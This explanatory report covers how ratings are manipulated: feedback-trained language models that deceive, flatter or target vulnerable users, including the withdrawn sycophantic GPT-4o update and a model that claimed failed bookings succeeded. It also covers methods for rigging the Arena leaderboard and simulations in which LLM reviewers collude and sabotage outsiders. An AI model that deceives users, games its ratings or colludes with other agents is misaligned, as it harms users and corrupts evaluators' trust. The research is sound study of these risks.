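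Training on approval often, but not always, increased deception in these simulations. False claims became more common in five of the six cases in the table. In the sixth, Llama's social media posts won more often but contained fewer false claims. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches again increased, on average by 18%, while the average for election disinformation did not change.

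El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, and these people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). However, neither the real nor the simulated audience received the products. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A customer who received a case made of something else could leave a one-star review, and training on such reviews might discourage the model from inventing such details.

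### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. User approval had misled the company in both training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the release. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

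OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

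Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

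OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help when users later discover that advice was bad, but less when they never find out or go on enjoying the flattery.

### Learning whom to flatter

A trial that reports average approval can miss harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Only 2% of these users were easy to win over with answers that encouraged them to give in.

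The model learned to encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It told them apart by details in their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find only about two with such users on average. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

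In another setting, the model learned to tell users it had made a booking when the booking tool had failed. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model instead began to talk users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment does not show how often real users reward them. The model is also small and old by current standards. But nobody told it to look for vulnerable users, and its ordinary safety training did not stop it from learning to target them.

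### Choosing the best of many versions

Developers also compete for public votes. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a request and votes for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which a model with score *x* beats one with score *y* with probability

1/(1 + 10^((*y* − *x*)/400)).

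A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win 64% of the time, and one with an 11-point lead 52%.

A developer can test many versions of a model under false names and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 versions that Meta tested in one month before releasing Llama 4. To find out how much luck affects a score, the researchers submitted the same model twice. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

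In its reply, Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. But a developer who publishes only the best result benefits from that noise. If chance gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average.

The two sides disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes arrive.

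New votes remove the effect of luck, but not an advantage that comes from suiting the tastes of Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added Arena data did little for other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters.

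Meta's Llama 4 entry is a clearer example of tailoring a model to voters. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, so both they and Arena had an interest in the dispute. Arena said that all developers could test multiple versions and that it published scores only for models available to the public. Willison was disappointed that the response did not address the practice of choosing the best score and withholding the rest.

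Arena has since changed its rules. Under a policy from LMArena (2025), if the site had tested more than ten versions of a model in parallel, the released version's score stayed "provisional" until that version received 2,000 new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now applies a similar label to any model that a developer tested anonymously before release. Developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately, although Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score.

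### How many votes it takes to move a model

Outsiders can also manipulate the ranking if they can tell which model wrote an answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple classifiers that recognised a chosen model's answers from their words, with more than 95% accuracy for most models. An attacker could then vote for that model whenever it appeared. The researchers used a simulation based on Arena's past votes to estimate how many votes an attacker would need to change the ranking.

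| Change in rank | Votes | Requests to the site |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to make far more requests than votes because the site chooses the models, and most pairs do not include the one the attacker wants to promote. Without defences, the main cost would be about $440 to build the classifier. Limiting each account would raise the cost. If an account could make only 100 requests, moving the model from fifth to first place would take 2,060 accounts.

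When Huang and colleagues published their study, Arena already used bot protection, limits on activity and checks for malicious users, and it knew of no real attack. Its May 2025 policy also lists an automated bot check on every chat and vote, a daily vote limit for each IP address, and removal of overused prompts. Arena was still planning optional user logins at that point.

An attacker can raise a chosen model's rank with fewer votes by voting on every pair of models, including pairs without the chosen model. A vote for a weak model over a close rival of the chosen model lowers the rival's score, which may lift the chosen model past it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, report that a few hundred such votes can improve a model's rank. In an idealised simulation where the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 votes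 raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four places when the attacker focused on the chosen model's own contests. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, where the attacker had to identify the models with a classifier, the average gain was three to five places.

Discarding votes for unlikely winners reduced the effect, but the chosen model still rose six or seven places under the strictest rule Min and colleagues tested.

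Some attacks do not require dishonest votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used about 100,000 Arena votes to simulate an attacker who asks questions only in a language that suits the model they want to promote. In the simulation, asking in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd to 18th place. The attacker could vote for the better answer every time, so a check for suspicious votes might miss the attack.

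A developer can also add copies of a competitor that its own model beats unusually often. Combining this with well-chosen questions raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten places.

Gaining two or three places took fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes, and the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. At that rate, a similar gain on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, might take up to 100,000. Fleisig and colleagues did not test their methods on a live leaderboard.

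### What cheating rates measure

The leaderboard attacks do not require the model itself to misbehave. Some testers record how often AI agents cheat on tasks, but these rates do not directly measure rating manipulation. In its own tests, AISI counts an agent as cheating if it goes beyond the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An agent that looks up the answers to a programming test would usually meet that definition, even if it did not influence any rater. A chatbot that flatters every customer may influence its ratings without breaking any rule.

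Measured cheating rates also depend on which tasks are chosen and how cheating is detected. AISI has a language model review each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the results as minimum estimates because the reviewing model may miss some cheating. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that its cheating figures count what its review tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. To measure rating manipulation, testers would have to let agents interact with the people or models that rate them, and check whether ratings rose more than the quality of the work did.

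## Collusion among people or agents who rate each other

A collusion ring is a group whose members agree to rate each other highly. It differs from lenient rating because the members have an agreement, and from a Sybil attack because they are separate people or agents, not identities controlled by one attacker. Members may also sabotage outsiders by rating them lower than they deserve.

Much of the research on collusion rings concerns computer science conferences, where reviewers often have papers of their own competing with the ones they judge.

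### What reviewers can gain

A large conference shows reviewers the titles and abstracts of papers and asks them to "bid" on the ones they want to review. Software combines the bids with a measure of how closely each paper matches each reviewer's publications, then assigns papers to reviewers to maximize the total fit. Reviewers score the papers, usually without seeing the authors' names, and discuss which ones to accept.

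Bidding on a paper takes little effort, and the organisers can't tell whether a reviewer's interest is genuine. Many papers receive very few positive bids (Xing and Brian, 2026, *Looking for Bidding Teammates*), so one insincere bid can strongly influence who reviews them.

The computer scientist Michael Littman wrote in *Communications of the ACM* (2021) that large conferences accepted only 15–25% of papers, and that some countries tied promotions and salaries to the number of papers a researcher got into certain conferences. Luck also mattered a great deal. In 2014, one AI conference had two committees independently review the same sample of papers. One committee rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted. When decisions are this uncertain, one enthusiastic reviewer can determine whether a paper is accepted.

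Reviewers can benefit from sabotaging rivals because places are limited. If a reviewer's low score keeps a rival's paper out, the reviewer's own paper might take its place.

### Rings that conferences have found

Littman described one collusion ring at an AI conference. Its members told each other the titles of their papers, hid their conflicts of interest and bid to review each other's work, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Those who were assigned the papers wrote very positive reviews. Some members sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered. Others temporarily changed their displayed names during the discussion, perhaps to avoid becoming known for supporting weak papers.

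Littman did not name the conference or publish the evidence its organisers had gathered, so outsiders can't check the account. Times Higher Education's *Researchers 'plot promotions using conference collusion rings'* (2021) reports that three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of such practices. Other researchers then contacted Littman with similar stories from elsewhere in computer science. The reports show that the problem extended beyond one conference, but they don't show how common it was.

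Recruitment has since become public. Xing and Brian describe posts in which people ask strangers to bid on their paper and score it highly, and offer to do the same in return. In August 2026, the AI association AAAI (2026) told its members that it had received evidence of attempts to coordinate bids. It warned that offenders could have their papers rejected without review or be banned for several years.

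### Why strangers would keep such a deal

If two reviewers agree to trade favorable reviews and will never deal with each other again, each does better by breaking the promise, however valuable a publication is. Once a reviewer has the partner's paper, writing a dishonest review takes effort and risks punishment. It does nothing for the reviewer's own paper, because the partner decides separately how to score that.

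However, conference deadlines recur every few months, and authors see the reviews of their own papers. Xing and Brian calculate when this is enough to hold a partnership together. Let *g* be the expected benefit of a partner's help at one conference and *w* the expected cost of helping in return. A partner who cheats gains *g* once and then gets no more help. A loyal partner gains *g* − *w* every time. If each future conference counts for a fraction δ of the one before it, loyalty pays when

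(*g* − *w*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *g*,

which simplifies to δ ≥ *w*/*g*. If helping costs a quarter of what it brings in, the deal holds as long as members value the next conference at least a quarter as much as the current one. A language model that drafts convincing praise lowers *w*, so it makes the deal easier to sustain.

### A simulated conference

Researchers use simulations to study collusion because they can't rerun a real conference without its colluders. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on 6,660 simulated conferences in which agents followed numerical rules and 90 in which language models made the decisions.

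The basic version of the model has 500 agents in five research areas, and each agent is both an author and a reviewer. In each of 20 rounds, the agents choose which papers to write, how much effort to put in and whether to fabricate results. Four reviewers from the same area score each paper, with some random error, and the top 27% in each area are accepted. The researchers adjusted the model until its honest version resembled real AI conferences. For example, two independent committees in the model disagree about 27% of papers, compared with 23% in an experiment at NeurIPS 2021.

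The researchers then let reviewers cheat. Saboteurs scored a paper two levels below its honest score, and colluders gave an ally's paper the top score. Organisers checked 1% of dishonest reviews and barred the reviewers responsible from submitting for two rounds.

For every 1% of reviews that were dishonest, collusion changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers, while sabotage changed 0.7%. But sabotage lowered the correlation between papers' scores and their quality by 0.20, and collusion left it almost unchanged.

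Rings also make sabotage more worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer gets a rival's paper rejected, and any of 50 rejected papers is equally likely to take its place. If two of the 50 belong to the reviewer, the expected gain is 2/50, or 0.04 acceptances. If the reviewer belongs to a ring of five with two such papers each, the ring's expected gain is 10/50, or 0.2, while the reviewer runs the same risk of getting caught.

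The conference's submission rules also affect how often agents sabotage rivals. When every agent could submit three papers a round, agents that made no random errors in their choices took 10% of their chances to sabotage. When agents with higher past scores could submit more papers, the rate rose to 61%, because a low score now also limited how many papers a rival could submit later.

### The exposure index

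A ring can only help a paper if one of its members gets to review it. Suppose the author has *m* allies in a pool of *A* people, including the author, and the conference picks *R* reviewers at random from the others. The expected number of allies among the reviewers is

*E* = *Rm*/(*A* − 1).

Li and colleagues call this the exposure index. They prove that the chance of getting at least one ally lies between 1 − e^(−*E*) and *E*. It can't exceed *E*, the expected number of allies, because every draw that includes an ally adds at least one to the count. The lower limit holds because each pick misses every ally with a probability of at most 1 − *m*/(*A* − 1), so all *R* picks miss them with a probability of at most (1 − *m*/(*A* − 1))^*R*, which is never more than e^(−*E*).

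With four reviewers, four allies and a pool of 100, *E* is 16/99, or about 0.16. This puts the chance of getting at least one ally between 14.9% and 16.2%, and the exact figure is 15.4%.

Bidding raises the chance that an author gets an ally as a reviewer. Suppose all four allies ask to review the paper, and the conference grants each request independently with a probability of 30% before filling the remaining places at random. All four requests fail with a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the author gets an ally at least 76% of the time.

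| People in the pool | Chance of an ally, random assignment | Chance of an ally, 30% of requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.4% | At least 76% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | At least 76% |
| 10,000 | 0.16% | At least 76% |

A larger pool helps under random assignment because the four allies make up a smaller share of it. It doesn't help when they can ask for the paper, because they no longer depend on the draw. If the conference grants each request with probability π, the chance that at least one of *m* allies gets the paper is at least 1 − (1 − π)^*m*, a formula that doesn't include the size of the pool.

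In the simulations, an ally's top score changed the decision for only about 31% of the papers that received one, mainly those near the cutoff. Even so, when the conference granted 30% of requests, a ring of 20 in a pool of 10,000 got 71% of its papers accepted through collusion, compared with 0.24% under random assignment.

The result assumes that π stays the same as the conference grows. At a real conference, more reviewers might compete for each paper, making any one bid less likely to succeed. But submissions have also grown, and bids can still strongly affect who reviews what. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* that more than half of the reviewers who made at least one positive bid received only papers they had bid on. This share is not π, since a reviewer may bid on many papers and receive only a few.

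### Language models that sabotage outsiders

Each of the 90 conferences that Li and colleagues ran with language models had 50 agents in one research area and lasted ten rounds. Most of the conferences with collusion had two fixed rings of five agents. The researchers told the models the rules, the possible penalties and their papers' chances, and asked for one decision at a time. Some conferences used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and others used Qwen3.7-Flash.

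In the main test, the researchers told ring members to maximise the whole ring's acceptances, which gave them a reason to sabotage outsiders. In another version, ring members counted only their own papers, so they had no more to gain from sabotage than anyone else. The table shows how often reviewers committed sabotage when they had the opportunity and every author had the same submission limit.

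| | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers outside rings, main test | 12% | 13% |
| Ring members who counted the ring's papers | 75% | 30% |
| Reviewers outside rings, second version | 12% | 15% |
| Ring members who counted only their own papers | 39% | 26% |

Removing the shared goal reduced the gap between ring members and other reviewers, but 44% of it remained for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. Agents that followed numerical rules showed no gap when they counted only their own papers. Ring membership itself therefore seems to have made the language models more hostile to outsiders than their goals required.

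Li and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that language models favour their own group. The wording of the instructions may also have contributed. It told ring members that they belonged to "an informal alliance of five researchers", which a model might have taken as a cue to act like a schemer. Li and colleagues plan to test other wordings and more models.

With DeepSeek agents and equal submission limits, the total quality of accepted papers was about 8% higher when the rules allowed sabotage than when everyone was honest, possibly because authors submitted more often. They chose to submit nothing in only 7% of their decisions, compared with 13% in the honest version. Since the conference accepts a fixed share of papers, more submissions mean more accepted papers, which raises the total.

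### How much a conference suffers

In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked collusion rings from bidding to review scores. They gave language-model agents the publication records of 140 real researchers and had them review 100 invented papers. Rings of two or three agents bid on each other's papers when the subject suited them. *CABAL* compares each simulated conference with an honest version that had the same papers and reviewers.

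When bidding was honest, a potential ally reviewed 28–30% of the papers the rings wanted to help. Coordinated bids raised this to 72–77%. Colluders scored these papers about two points higher, on a scale of 1 to 10, than the honest reviewers of the same papers did. With three reviews each, the papers' average scores were almost 0.9 points higher than in the honest version.

Collusion had modest effects on the conference as a whole. Even when half of the reviewing authors colluded, the average score rose only from 4.34 to 4.72, and the correlation between scores and quality fell from 0.80 to 0.78. With or without collusion, about 23 of the 30 highest-scoring papers were among the 30 best.

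Collusion can harm individual authors without much effect on the average quality of the papers a conference accepts. In a simulation by Xing and Brian, one pair of colluders raised the chance of acceptance for each of their papers from 25.0% to 28.2%. When 5% of reviewers colluded in the most effective way, 70 papers by honest authors lost their places. Average quality barely changed because most of the papers that gained or lost a place were close to the cutoff, and so were similar in quality.

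Larger alliances did more damage in another test, in which Li and colleagues let agents that followed numerical rules choose their own allies. In research areas of 100 agents, a limit of five allies each reduced the total quality of accepted papers by 0.6%. With a limit of 50, agents had 34 allies on average and the loss was 16%. With no limit, they allied with half of their area and the loss was 35%. The findings on small rings in *CABAL* are consistent with these results, but they cannot show that collusion is harmless when most people take part.

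These simulations explain how collusion works better than they predict how much of it occurs. Li and colleagues could match their model to real acceptance rates, but had to assume how often organisers catch cheats. *CABAL* simulates the review scores but not the discussion or the final decision, where honest reviewers could overrule a colluder. Language models may also respond to an alliance quite differently from researchers with reputations to lose.

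### Randomised assignment

Organisers struggle to identify collusion rings from bids alone, because people who work on the same subject have honest reasons to bid on each other's papers. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding* (2025), by Jecmen and colleagues, found that colluders in one dataset could be assigned to review up to 30% of each other's papers without being detected. Organisers can limit collusion without identifying the colluders by changing how the software assigns papers.

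Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed limiting the probability of assigning each reviewer to each paper. The software first chooses probabilities that maximize the expected fit between reviewers and papers within these limits, with each paper's probabilities adding up to the number of reviews it needs. It then draws a random assignment that matches those probabilities and respects everyone's workload. With a limit of 50%, a paper that needs three reviews must have at least six possible reviewers, and no bid can give a colluder more than a 50% chance of being assigned that paper.

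The researchers tested this on data from the 2018 ICLR conference. Under the usual method, the eighth-best match among reviewers for a paper would never receive it without bidding, but could guarantee getting it with a dishonest bid. The 50% limit cut the dishonest bidder's chance to 50%. It also restricts "torpedo reviewing", in which someone bids on a paper in order to reject it.

The drawback is that some papers go to less suitable reviewers. Cui and colleagues measured this loss in suitability for the method they built for AAAI 2026. In *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (2026), they also measured it for several methods on an invented conference. The table compares their results with those of the ICLR test.

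| Conference | Restrictions | Share of the best possible fit |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 data, 911 papers | 50% limit for each pair | 90.8% |
| Invented conference, 20,000 papers | 90% limit for each pair | 99.9% |
| AAAI 2026, first phase, 22,495 papers | A limit for each pair, and penalties for mutual bids and other risks | 97.2% |

At AAAI 2026, the usual method would have created 950 cases in which two people bid on and then reviewed each other's papers, while the new method created none. The new method's loss of fit may look worse than it was, because the measure of fit includes bids, so ignoring a colluder's bid counts as a loss. These figures don't measure the quality of the reviews.

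Random assignment also makes it harder for colluders to trust each other. In the simulation by Xing and Brian, it cut the chance that the most sophisticated colluders would get a partner's paper from 67% to 31%, while keeping 96.8% of the fit. If a partner doesn't get the paper, the other colluder can't tell whether the partner was unlucky or never bid. Xing and Brian recommend publishing the limit so that colluders know this. Old friends who already trust each other would be less affected.

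Capping each reviewer's chance of getting a requested paper at 50% does little against a ring, because each member gets a separate chance. According to Li and colleagues, organisers would have to grant no more than 2.6% of a five-member ring's requests to keep the chance that one member reviews another's paper below 10%. If that limit applied to everyone, a paper that needs four reviews would require at least 154 possible reviewers, many of whom would probably know little about the subject. Organisers can reduce this problem by setting very low limits only for risky pairs, such as people who have worked together before.

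Another approach is to forbid reciprocal reviews. AAAI says that the main assignment rounds for its 2027 conference will not let two people who bid on each other's papers review each other. A ring of three can evade this if each member reviews the next one's paper. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies assignments without such longer cycles. In Xing and Brian's simulation, banning direct swaps reduced the success rate of simple pairs only from 31% to 26%. One partner could still do the other a favour and have it returned at a later conference.

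### Employees who choose their own reviewers

None of these studies examined a workplace, but the exposure index suggests a problem with letting employees choose who reviews them. An employee who may name three reviewers and has three willing friends can get a favourable review every time. In the model, this is equivalent to granting every request for a reviewer, so hiring more people does not reduce the risk.

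Suppose instead that a manager draws the three reviewers at random from 40 colleagues who know the employee's work, four of whom are allies. The chance of drawing at least one ally is 28%. If only ten colleagues know the work and four of them are allies, the chance rises to 83%. A small team therefore gets little protection from a random draw, and widening the pool would bring in people who can't judge the work.

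Sabotage is also more likely where a company gives out a fixed number of top grades, because a low score for one colleague can free a top grade for another. Companies that have AI agents review each other's work may be able to use a larger pool of reviewers, because an agent can check a result without having worked with whoever produced it. The results with DeepSeek and Qwen suggest that such a company should also test whether telling its agents they belong to a team changes how they score everyone else.

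## Rules about who may rate and how ratings count

Conferences can limit collusion by assigning reviewers at random, but a marketplace can't tell people whom to buy from. It can still decide who may leave a rating, when others see it and how much it counts. Such rules can work without proof that a particular rating is fake, but they can also make it harder for honest newcomers to give or earn ratings.

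### Proof of a transaction

In 2011, Expedia let people review a hotel only if they had booked at least one night there through its website in the previous six months, while TripAdvisor let anyone post a review. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) used this difference to look for fake reviews by comparing the two sites' reviews of the same 2,931 American hotels.

Hotels averaged 3.95 stars on Expedia and 3.52 on TripAdvisor, but the sites have different users, so this gap alone proves little. The researchers tested whether the gap depended on how much a hotel's owner, or a neighbour's owner, stood to gain from cheating. An owner with one hotel risks only that hotel's reputation by posting a fake review, while a company with 41 hotels may damage the reputation of all of them to help just one. After it emerged that an executive at an Irish hotel had solicited positive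 reviews, TripAdvisor also removed reviews of other hotels in the same group.

The reviews followed these incentives. Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimate that a hotel near such an independent had about six more fake one- or two-star reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews in total.

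These differences are between types of hotel, so they don't show how many reviews were fake overall. TripAdvisor's users may also like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, but that would not easily explain the bad reviews of neighbouring hotels, because few travellers know or care who owns the hotel next door. The booking rule therefore probably deterred many fake reviews, though the study can't show that Expedia had none.

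Sellers can get round a rule that only paying customers may rate by refunding the buyer. The Amazon sellers whom Sherry He and colleagues tracked repaid reviewers through PayPal, so Amazon recorded a real purchase and marked the review as verified. A hotel owner could book one of their own rooms. If the booking site keeps 15% of a $100 price, the fake review costs $15 on a night when the room would have stayed empty, though investigators could trace the card payment. Agents make this easier, because an owner can have one of their agents buy from another and keep the money. That weakens the proposal by Xiong and colleagues that reviewers of registered agents should have to cite a real payment.

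The rule also excludes honest guests who booked elsewhere. Hotels in the study averaged 42 reviews on Expedia, about a third as many as on TripAdvisor, though the booking rule may not be the only reason. With fewer reviews, each fake that gets through shifts the average more. Raising a mean from 4.0 to 4.2 stars takes 30 five-star fakes if a hotel already has 120 reviews, but only 11 if it has 42. A new hotel also takes longer to build up reviews.

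A site could instead ignore reviewers with no history. One-time reviewers wrote 23% of the TripAdvisor reviews, and their ratings were more extreme than average. However, Mayzlin and colleagues found weaker signs of manipulation when they looked at these reviews alone. Removing them would have discarded many honest guests' reviews without clearly removing the fakes.

### Hiding ratings to prevent retaliation

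Even a genuine customer may not give an honest rating. Until 2007, eBay published each rating as soon as a buyer or seller left it, so the other party could see it before giving their own. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions. When both sides complained, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases, typically within a day of the buyer's complaint. Many buyers probably kept quiet to avoid a complaint in return. Two thirds of users with any feedback had a perfect record, but an earlier study estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of purchases.

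The researchers, who were advising eBay, tested two reforms in a laboratory market. In the first, nobody saw either rating until both sides had rated or a deadline had passed. In the second, the old public ratings remained, but buyers could also leave a detailed rating that the seller could not answer. Participants traded for 60 rounds, and sellers chose how much of the promised quality to deliver.

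| | Open ratings | Simultaneous reveal | Open ratings plus detailed seller ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the value created by trade | – | 16% | 27% |
| Lowest seller score at which buying was a good bet | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | About 50% | About 80% | About 80% |

Only the 27% increase was large enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. The second row matters most for honest newcomers. A new seller needed a net score of six under open ratings before buyers had good reason to trust them, but a net score of one was enough under either reform.

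eBay introduced detailed seller ratings in 2007. It showed only their average, and only after a seller had received at least ten. Buyers made use of the secrecy, and about 15% of those who gave the lowest detailed rating still left a positive public one. Sellers responded to these buyers with a negative rating 0.4% of the time, compared with 46.8% when the buyer also complained publicly. In 2008, eBay went further and barred sellers from giving buyers anything but positive ratings.

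Each version has a drawback. A seller with nine detailed ratings has no average to show, and sellers who may only praise buyers can't warn others about a dishonest buyer. With simultaneous reveal, a dishonest seller can keep a buyer's complaint hidden until the deadline by withholding their own rating, and go on cheating in the meantime.

Airbnb tested simultaneous reveal in a randomized experiment on real customers in May and June 2014. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, found small effects. Five-star ratings fell from 74% to 73% of guests' ratings, and reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14% of guests' reviews. Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, put the fall in guests' average rating at 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star. Guests left one-star ratings 31% less often, which the researchers attribute to less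 retaliation against critical hosts. Both sides also wrote more reviews, partly because they were curious about what the other had written.

Fradkin and colleagues found that the change did not detectably improve the market or reduce adverse selection, in which poor listings win bookings because guests can't tell them from good ones. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin describes a second Airbnb experiment, in which a $25 coupon for reviewing brought in more reviews and lowered the share with five stars by eight percentage points. But guests ended up with less suitable listings, apparently because the additional reviews, though harsher, were less closely related to quality.

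Retaliation may also have been a smaller problem on Airbnb than in the laboratory. Nearly three quarters of guests who left a rating gave five stars even when the host could not retaliate. Some had excellent stays, but others may have been reluctant to harm a host they had met, much as the employers Filippas and colleagues studied were reluctant to harm freelancers.

When colleagues review each other, an employer could reveal all the reviews at the same time. This would protect an honest reviewer from an immediate low mark in retaliation. Two friends could still agree to trade top marks at their colleagues' expense, and each would eventually see whether the other had kept the deal. Publishing only averages would make this harder to check, but if an average required ratings from ten colleagues, nobody in a team of six could ever receive one.

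### Trust that travels along known links

A buyer can also ignore strangers' ratings and rely on people they know and the people those people trust. Suppose Maya wants to buy from Pavel, whom she has never met. She knows Noor and Omar, who have both dealt with him. Each person sets a limit on how much they would entrust to another.

| Who trusts whom | Limit |
|---|---|
| Maya trusts Noor | $50 |
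| Maya trusts Omar | $30 |
| Noor trusts Pavel | $20 |
| Omar trusts Pavel | $40 |

A path can carry no more than the smallest limit on it. Maya can therefore trust Pavel with $20 through Noor and $30 through Omar, or $50 in total. If Pavel creates 1,000 fake identities that trust one another with a million dollars each, Maya can still send no more than $50 to the whole group. Maya, Noor and Omar together can risk at most $60, because every payment to the group must pass through Noor's $20 link or Omar's $40 link.

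Zhang and colleagues apply this principle to payments between agents in their AgentValve system. When an agent pays $20, the system reserves $20 of trust on every link along the path from buyer to seller, so that two payments can't use the same trust at once. If the buyer gives a positive rating, the system releases the reserved trust and adds $20 to a direct link from buyer to seller. After a negative rating, every link on the path permanently loses $20. If the buyer gives a neutral rating, or none before the deadline, the system only releases the reserved trust. The buyer doesn't get the money back, but the trust limits cap what dishonest sellers can take from honest agents at any one time.

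The researchers added up to 10,000 fake identities to a network derived from real Ethereum payments. Under a rule that counted positive ratings, the amount honest agents could lose grew in proportion to the number of fakes, but with AgentValve it stayed the same. This follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies the limits correctly.

This protection costs honest newcomers money. A new seller has no incoming links, so it buys one from a founding member for a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives. For example, it pays $100 to accept $100 of first orders. An attacker who enters, cheats once up to that limit and leaves gains nothing, but an honest seller has to recover the fee from later sales. Someone must also choose the founding members, whom AgentValve assumes to be honest.

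Many payments may not get through. The Ethereum network had only 1,055 members and 1,628 links. Of 100 sampled payments, 44 were larger than the links could carry, even with no limit on the number or length of paths. Nearly all payments succeeded in larger, denser networks that the researchers invented, as long as the system allowed long enough paths and at least two paths per payment.

The cap also doesn't limit losses over time. A dishonest seller can serve customers well for months, gain larger links from their positive ratings and then cheat. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the trust returns and the seller can cheat again.

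Buyers can also attack the network by using false complaints to destroy trust between honest members. Zhang and colleagues prove that for each dollar dishonest buyers have paid to honest sellers, they can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of trust, where *H* is the maximum number of links in a path. If paths can have up to ten links, the limit is $9 of trust per dollar paid. But the calculation doesn't include refunds, so an attacker who gets the original payment back can do the same damage for less money.

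### Vouching and limits on newcomers

Open-source projects also use personal trust to decide whose code to consider. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch, an experimental project in which contributors can't take part until a trusted maintainer vouches for them. In 2026, GitHub's own controls let maintainers restrict pull requests to existing collaborators, turn them off, or temporarily limit what certain users can do. GitHub was also considering requirements for submitting a pull request, such as a link to a listed task.

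GitHub gives no figures on how well these measures work, but two agents described earlier show what they might catch. Kai Gritun seldom opened more than one pull request in the same project, so a per-project cap on newcomers' pull requests would hardly have slowed it, though a cap across all of GitHub would have. MJ Rathbun was responding to a listed task, so it could have met a rule requiring pull requests to link to one. Restricting pull requests to collaborators would have stopped both agents, but it would also have blocked all other outside contributors.

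Under a vouching rule, Kai Gritun would have had to convince a maintainer in each project before submitting code. It might often have succeeded, because it discussed its changes competently. If only trusted maintainers can vouch, accepted fakes can't vouch for more fakes, as they do in Douceur's example, but maintainers get another task when many are already short of time.

GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith, so it makes its controls optional. A student who knows nobody in a project has the most trouble finding someone to vouch for them. GitHub also wants to give more recognition to work other than code, such as sorting bug reports or improving documentation. This would give newcomers another way to show they understand a project, but agents can do much of that work too.

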